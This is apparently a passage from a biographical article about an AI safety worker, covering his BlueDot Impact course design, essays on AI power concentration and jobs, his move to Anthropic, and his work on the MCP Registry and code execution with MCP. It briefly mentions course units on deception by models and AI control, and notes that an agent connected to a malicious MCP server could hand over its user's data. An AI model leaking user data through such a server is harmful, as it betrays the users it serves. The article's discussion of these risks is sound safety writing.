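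Jones suggested a separate five-session introduction that anyone could start at any time, without applying, and take at their own pace. Participants would pass or fail based on automatically marked assignments. Graduates could then take a short core course with a facilitator, and anyone who wanted to do a project could join a separate project course. Making the project optional would suit people already working in AI safety, some of whom had decided not to apply because they didn't need another project.

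The main risk was that fewer people would do projects once they were optional. In the proposal, published on BlueDot Impact's blog, Jones wrote that the alignment course had got more and better projects when BlueDot made the project phase more mandatory, but that BlueDot had changed "a huge number of other things" at the same time. He hoped that people who chose to do a project would be more committed, but called this highly speculative.

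BlueDot soon adopted part of the idea. By December 2024 it was offering a separate course called Intro to Transformative AI, although this still had fixed dates and an application deadline, unlike the open course Jones had described. People had to take this course or an equivalent before joining the AI Alignment Fast-Track, which covered an adapted version of the alignment curriculum in five days, with two hours of study and a 90-minute discussion each day. The last round of the Fast-Track began on 24 February 2025, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*.

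### The later technical course

BlueDot Impact now teaches this material in a course called Technical AI Safety. In a call for new specialists, it names Jones among its previous ones, but there is no record that he designed the new course.

The 2025 version, *Technical AI Safety*, was a six-week course that covered RLHF, filtering training data, testing models for dangerous behaviour, and deception by models, according to a participant's outline. In the current version, participants can choose to study safety testing by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, according to BlueDot Impact's list of units.

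The weekly routine has barely changed since 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Participants still prepare on their own, then meet on Zoom with a facilitator in groups of about eight. The course is still free, and BlueDot still matches people to groups by availability. Participants can now also take the course in six days instead of six weeks.

Projects are now separate from the course, as Jones had proposed. BlueDot Impact says graduates can apply for a Project Sprint, in which they work with an AI safety expert, and those accepted can apply for a rapid grant to pay for computing power. The basics of machine learning have also moved out of the course, into a two-hour, self-paced introduction. The syllabus still covers RLHF, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, as well as AI control, which Jones had considered dropping.

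## Views on AI risk and work at Anthropic

In January 2025, while still at BlueDot Impact, Jones published *Alignment is not all you need* (Jones, 2025), about dangers that would remain even if researchers solved alignment, the subject of the course he had led. He assumes that within a few years AI systems may be able to do the work of most people with remote jobs. He doesn't defend this assumption at length, and tells readers who reject it that the article probably isn't for them.

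People in AI safety usually sort the risks into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. Jones expected malfunctions to largely fade as systems became more competent. He thought society could deal with most misuse by improving cybersecurity and using existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today. Nobody was sure how to fix misalignment, but Jones complained that this list can hide the problems that would remain after it was fixed.

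One of these is coordination. The first company or country to have advanced AI stands to gain so much that it may rush to deploy it without properly applying the alignment methods it has. A developer that slows down to be careful may lose the lead to one that doesn't. National regulation can't prevent this, because the developers building the most advanced models are spread across several countries, and international agreements are slow to make and tempting to break. Jones saw some hope in compute governance, which would enforce an agreement by controlling the chips that AI needs, but he saw little practical action on it.

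Even if countries agreed and everybody deployed only AI that obeys its developer, somebody would still control it. The machines of the industrial revolution made workers more productive, but advanced AI might replace them, so whoever controlled it would control most of the world's productive capacity. Jones feared that the first to control it could gain overwhelming military superiority, outcompete every other economy and then set global policy. Giving everyone access would be hard because the leader would have to choose to share. If companies released their models for anyone to download, power would pass to whoever had the most computers to run them on, and terrorists could download them too.

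Even if the leader had no wish to dominate, people could lose their economic bargaining power, because nobody would need their labour. Jones didn't think a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would solve this by itself. He drew on an idea that his colleague Luke Drago had named the "intelligence curse". Countries that get most of their wealth from resources such as oil tend to develop poor institutions and high inequality. AI could put every country in that position, and a government that gets nothing in return from its people has little reason to keep paying them. Jones also doubted that anyone could persuade the US to share huge amounts of wealth with Russia and China.

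The comparison with oil has exceptions. Norway kept its good institutions after finding oil, probably because they were already in place, so a lot may depend on what governments are like when advanced AI arrives. That would be a reason to start early, as Jones wanted.

He also disputed the usual assurances about jobs. New technology had created new work before, but he thought AI could do the new jobs too, and that the change might take three years, compared with about 60 for the industrial revolution. He doubted that people's willingness to pay extra for handmade things could support more than a tiny fraction of the population, noting that even billionaires don't buy handmade phones. He thought manual work might last longer, but that wages would crash as everyone who had lost a desk job competed for it.

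### What "alignment" covers

One reader replied that solving alignment would resolve most of this. The reader argued that a company that fails to align its AI is in as much danger as everyone else, so it would have every reason to use a solution once it had one. An AI aligned with human values would run the economy for humanity's benefit without people needing to keep control of it. The reader would also rather trust the winner of the race than a crowd of owners, any one of whom might seek revenge.

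Jones answered that he was using "alignment" more narrowly, as in the course, to mean getting an AI system to try to do what its creators intend. He said such a system could serve its creators' interests perfectly and still be bad for the world. The creators would be fine, so fear for their own lives would not push them to build one that served humanity. He agreed that an AI acting in the best interests of all humans would probably solve the power and economic problems, but thought that defining alignment this way bundled several problems together and could make them harder to solve. He also agreed that having powerful adversaries with advanced AI was a bad plan, but said that before anyone wins the race, people can make it more likely that the winner will behave well.

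The reader accepted this and suggested that the economic problem then becomes part of the power problem, since the outcome depends on what the people in control decide. That seems right. Jones's reply is less convincing on coordination. Any developer wants its AI to obey its own staff, so the reader's point about incentives still holds for alignment in the narrow sense. The greater danger is that a developer in a race underestimates the risk or skips tests that would have shown its method wasn't working.

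Another reader asked why Jones put so much weight on people's economic power, since a world with advanced AI might not have anything like a traditional economy. This reader cared more about resolving conflicts of interest fairly and preventing anyone from seizing control of the AI.

Jones describes his worries more briefly on his website, which he has updated since joining Anthropic. He thinks powerful AI could pose serious challenges in the next couple of years. If many people control it, some may use it for catastrophic attacks such as bioterrorism. If only a few do, the world might end up as a stable totalitarian state. Both scenarios assume that humans manage to control AI at all.

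Jones gives misuse more weight on the home page than in the article and no longer mentions jobs, but a few lines are too little to conclude that he has changed his mind. They do make clearer a dilemma that he only touched on in the article when discussing downloadable models: spreading control of AI more widely makes tyranny less likely but terrorism more likely.

### Policy and strategy

Jones had already written about what governments could do in *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), which explains specific practices, from compute governance to liability rules, that people were exploring in August 2024. He wrote it because earlier summaries had named broad areas of work but rarely described what a regulator would do in them. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Jones has also argued that OpenAI needs to comply with British and EU cybersecurity regulations, and that researchers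 who want to influence policy should make their papers free to read because officials lack access to journals. He doesn't say what he advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to do.

In January 2025 Jones spent over 100 hours on AI safety strategy, reading more than 50 plans and interviewing at least ten researchers. BlueDot Impact (2025) published the resulting overview on its blog. In some plans, a coalition of countries safely builds advanced AI first. In others, countries agree not to build the most dangerous systems and send inspectors to check, or rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Within a single country, responsible developers could try to stay ahead of careless ones, or society could build up its defences. Jones thought different groups should probably pursue different strategies at once, since nobody knows which will work.

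The overview also includes Jones's own plan for aligning human-level AI. Developers would keep harmful capabilities out of the model, reduce any motivation to do harm, and control its actions in case the other measures failed. They would then use the human-level AI to align superintelligence.

This is in slight tension with *Alignment is not all you need*, where Jones rejects the suggestion that AI could solve the problems of power and jobs, arguing that it may not be good enough to help until it is capable enough to cause them. The two positions are consistent if human-level AI can speed up alignment research, which is mostly technical, before it upends governments and job markets, though the time between the two could be short.

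### The move to Anthropic

*Alignment is not all you need* ends with an invitation to apply for a job at BlueDot, so Jones was still on the staff in January 2025. By July, BlueDot was citing his move to Anthropic in a job advert. He updated the strategy overview in June, which suggests he moved in early summer, but he could have made the update after leaving. In the overview, he mentions drawing on two and a half years in the field, which puts his start in AI safety in the second half of 2022.

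There is no public record of why he left BlueDot or chose Anthropic. None of his LessWrong posts is about the move.

Joe Carlsmith explained a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and was joining Anthropic to help specify how Claude should behave. He thought the risks from AI were substantial and supported restraint in building more capable systems, but argued, with some uncertainty, that he might be able to do the most for safety at a frontier company. He would hold shares in Anthropic, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, though he recognised that they might still distort his incentives. A reader asked why he was taking the shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. The question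 is fair, because someone who can afford a loss still has a reason to avoid it. Carlsmith's reasons for joining may differ from Jones's.

### Reinforcement learning

The RL infrastructure Jones works on runs a model through huge numbers of tasks across many machines and scores the results. He says he is particularly interested in using RL to make models better at things that help with safety. These include alignment research, which his own alignment plan would rely on AI to do, and defensive technology, such as tools for preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics.

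Jones doesn't say how much of his time these aims take up or what has come of them. The RL infrastructure used to train a model to do alignment research can also be used to train it to write code, or to do research that makes models more capable. How much Jones's work helps with safety therefore depends largely on what Anthropic chooses to train its models for.

### The MCP Registry

His work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is easier to follow because it is public. MCP servers are programs that connect AI systems to other software, and Jones wrote one for Airtable. By late 2025 developers had built thousands of these servers, and the MCP Registry is the official public catalogue.

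According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a developer lists a server by submitting a short file with the server's name, where to find it, how to run it and what it does. The code stays wherever the developer published it, such as on npm. Each name starts with a GitHub account or web domain that the developer must prove they control, so only Jones can publish under a name that starts with "io.github.domdomegg". This makes it hard to pass off a fake as a well-known company's official server.

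AI applications are supposed to get the Registry's entries through marketplaces rather than directly. Marketplaces copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add features such as ratings. The Registry doesn't accept private servers, such as those that only one company's staff can reach, but a company can run its own catalogue in the same format.

The Registry also does not scan servers for security problems, leaving that to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at the launch that anyone can report an entry for spam, malicious code or impersonation, and that the maintainers can then remove it. A verified name shows who published a server, but users still have to decide whether to trust the publisher. An agent connected to a malicious server could hand over its user's data.

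Jones joined the MCP Registry project late. In February 2025 the protocol's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, asked two outside teams to help build a catalogue, and Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP led the early work. The launch announcement, *Introducing the MCP Registry* (2025), by Soria Parra, Jones and colleagues, credits Jones with joining "to drive the project towards the launch", which took place on 8 September 2025. Jones was one of the announcement's five authors, so this is partly his own account. But four days before the launch, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025) listed him as one of three key maintainers, alongside Antanavicius and Toby Padilla of GitHub.

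The September release was a preview, and the maintainers warned that they might still make changes that broke other people's software. They spent the autumn trying to settle the format. Jones did some of the small jobs, such as adding support for server icons. In November he suggested a website for the Registry. It would be for people publishing servers, not for agents looking for them, to keep the project from growing further.

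### Code execution with MCP

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Code execution with MCP*, an article about the drawbacks of giving an agent many tools. Jones and Conor Kelly wrote it, according to *Attribution to Anthropic Research*, a credits file for another developer's software that uses the article's method. Willison (2025) linked to the article on 4 November in a blog post with the same title.

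Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often about the length of a short word, and using more tokens raises costs and slows answers. Most applications start by showing the model a description of every connected tool. With thousands of tools, this can take hundreds of thousands of tokens before the model reads the request. In the article's main example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales record in Salesforce, a customer database. The model reads the whole transcript, then writes it all out again to send it to Salesforce. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes in the copying.

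In Anthropic's proposed method, the tools appear as files in folders. The agent looks through the folders, opens the two files it needs and writes a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it to Salesforce without sending it through the model. The method cuts the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%.

An agent with only a few tools and short documents would save much less. *Code Execution with MCP* (Sezer, 2025) compared the two methods and found that writing code used 77.4% fewer tokens but was 7% slower, averaging 10.4 seconds against 9.7. The agent succeeded every time with both methods, so the test was too easy to show whether writing code makes agents more reliable.

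The article acknowledges that the internet company Cloudflare had published similar findings under the name "Code Mode". Willison had stopped using MCP with coding agents because he found command-line tools more effective, and he saw the article as a way to bring the two approaches closer.

The article is mostly about efficiency, but the method also affects safety. A program can copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet into Salesforce while the model receives only placeholders, and developers can set fixed rules about where data may go. But the agent is also running code it wrote itself. Anthropic warned that this requires a secure, isolated environment, limits on computing resources and monitoring, which add work and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid.

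### Present role

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. By then the protocol had 10,000 active servers, and developers were downloading its programming kits over 97 million times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*.

Jones has since stepped back from the Registry. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, which dates from April 2026, lists him as an emeritus member. Antanavicius (2026) removed him from the Registry's maintainers on 3 June in *chore*, a routine update to the project's access list. Neither document gives a reason. He remained a maintainer of MCPB, a format for packing an MCP server into a single, easily installed file. In July 2026 the Registry was still in preview, with no date for a full release, and the charter still listed Anthropic as Jones's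 employer.
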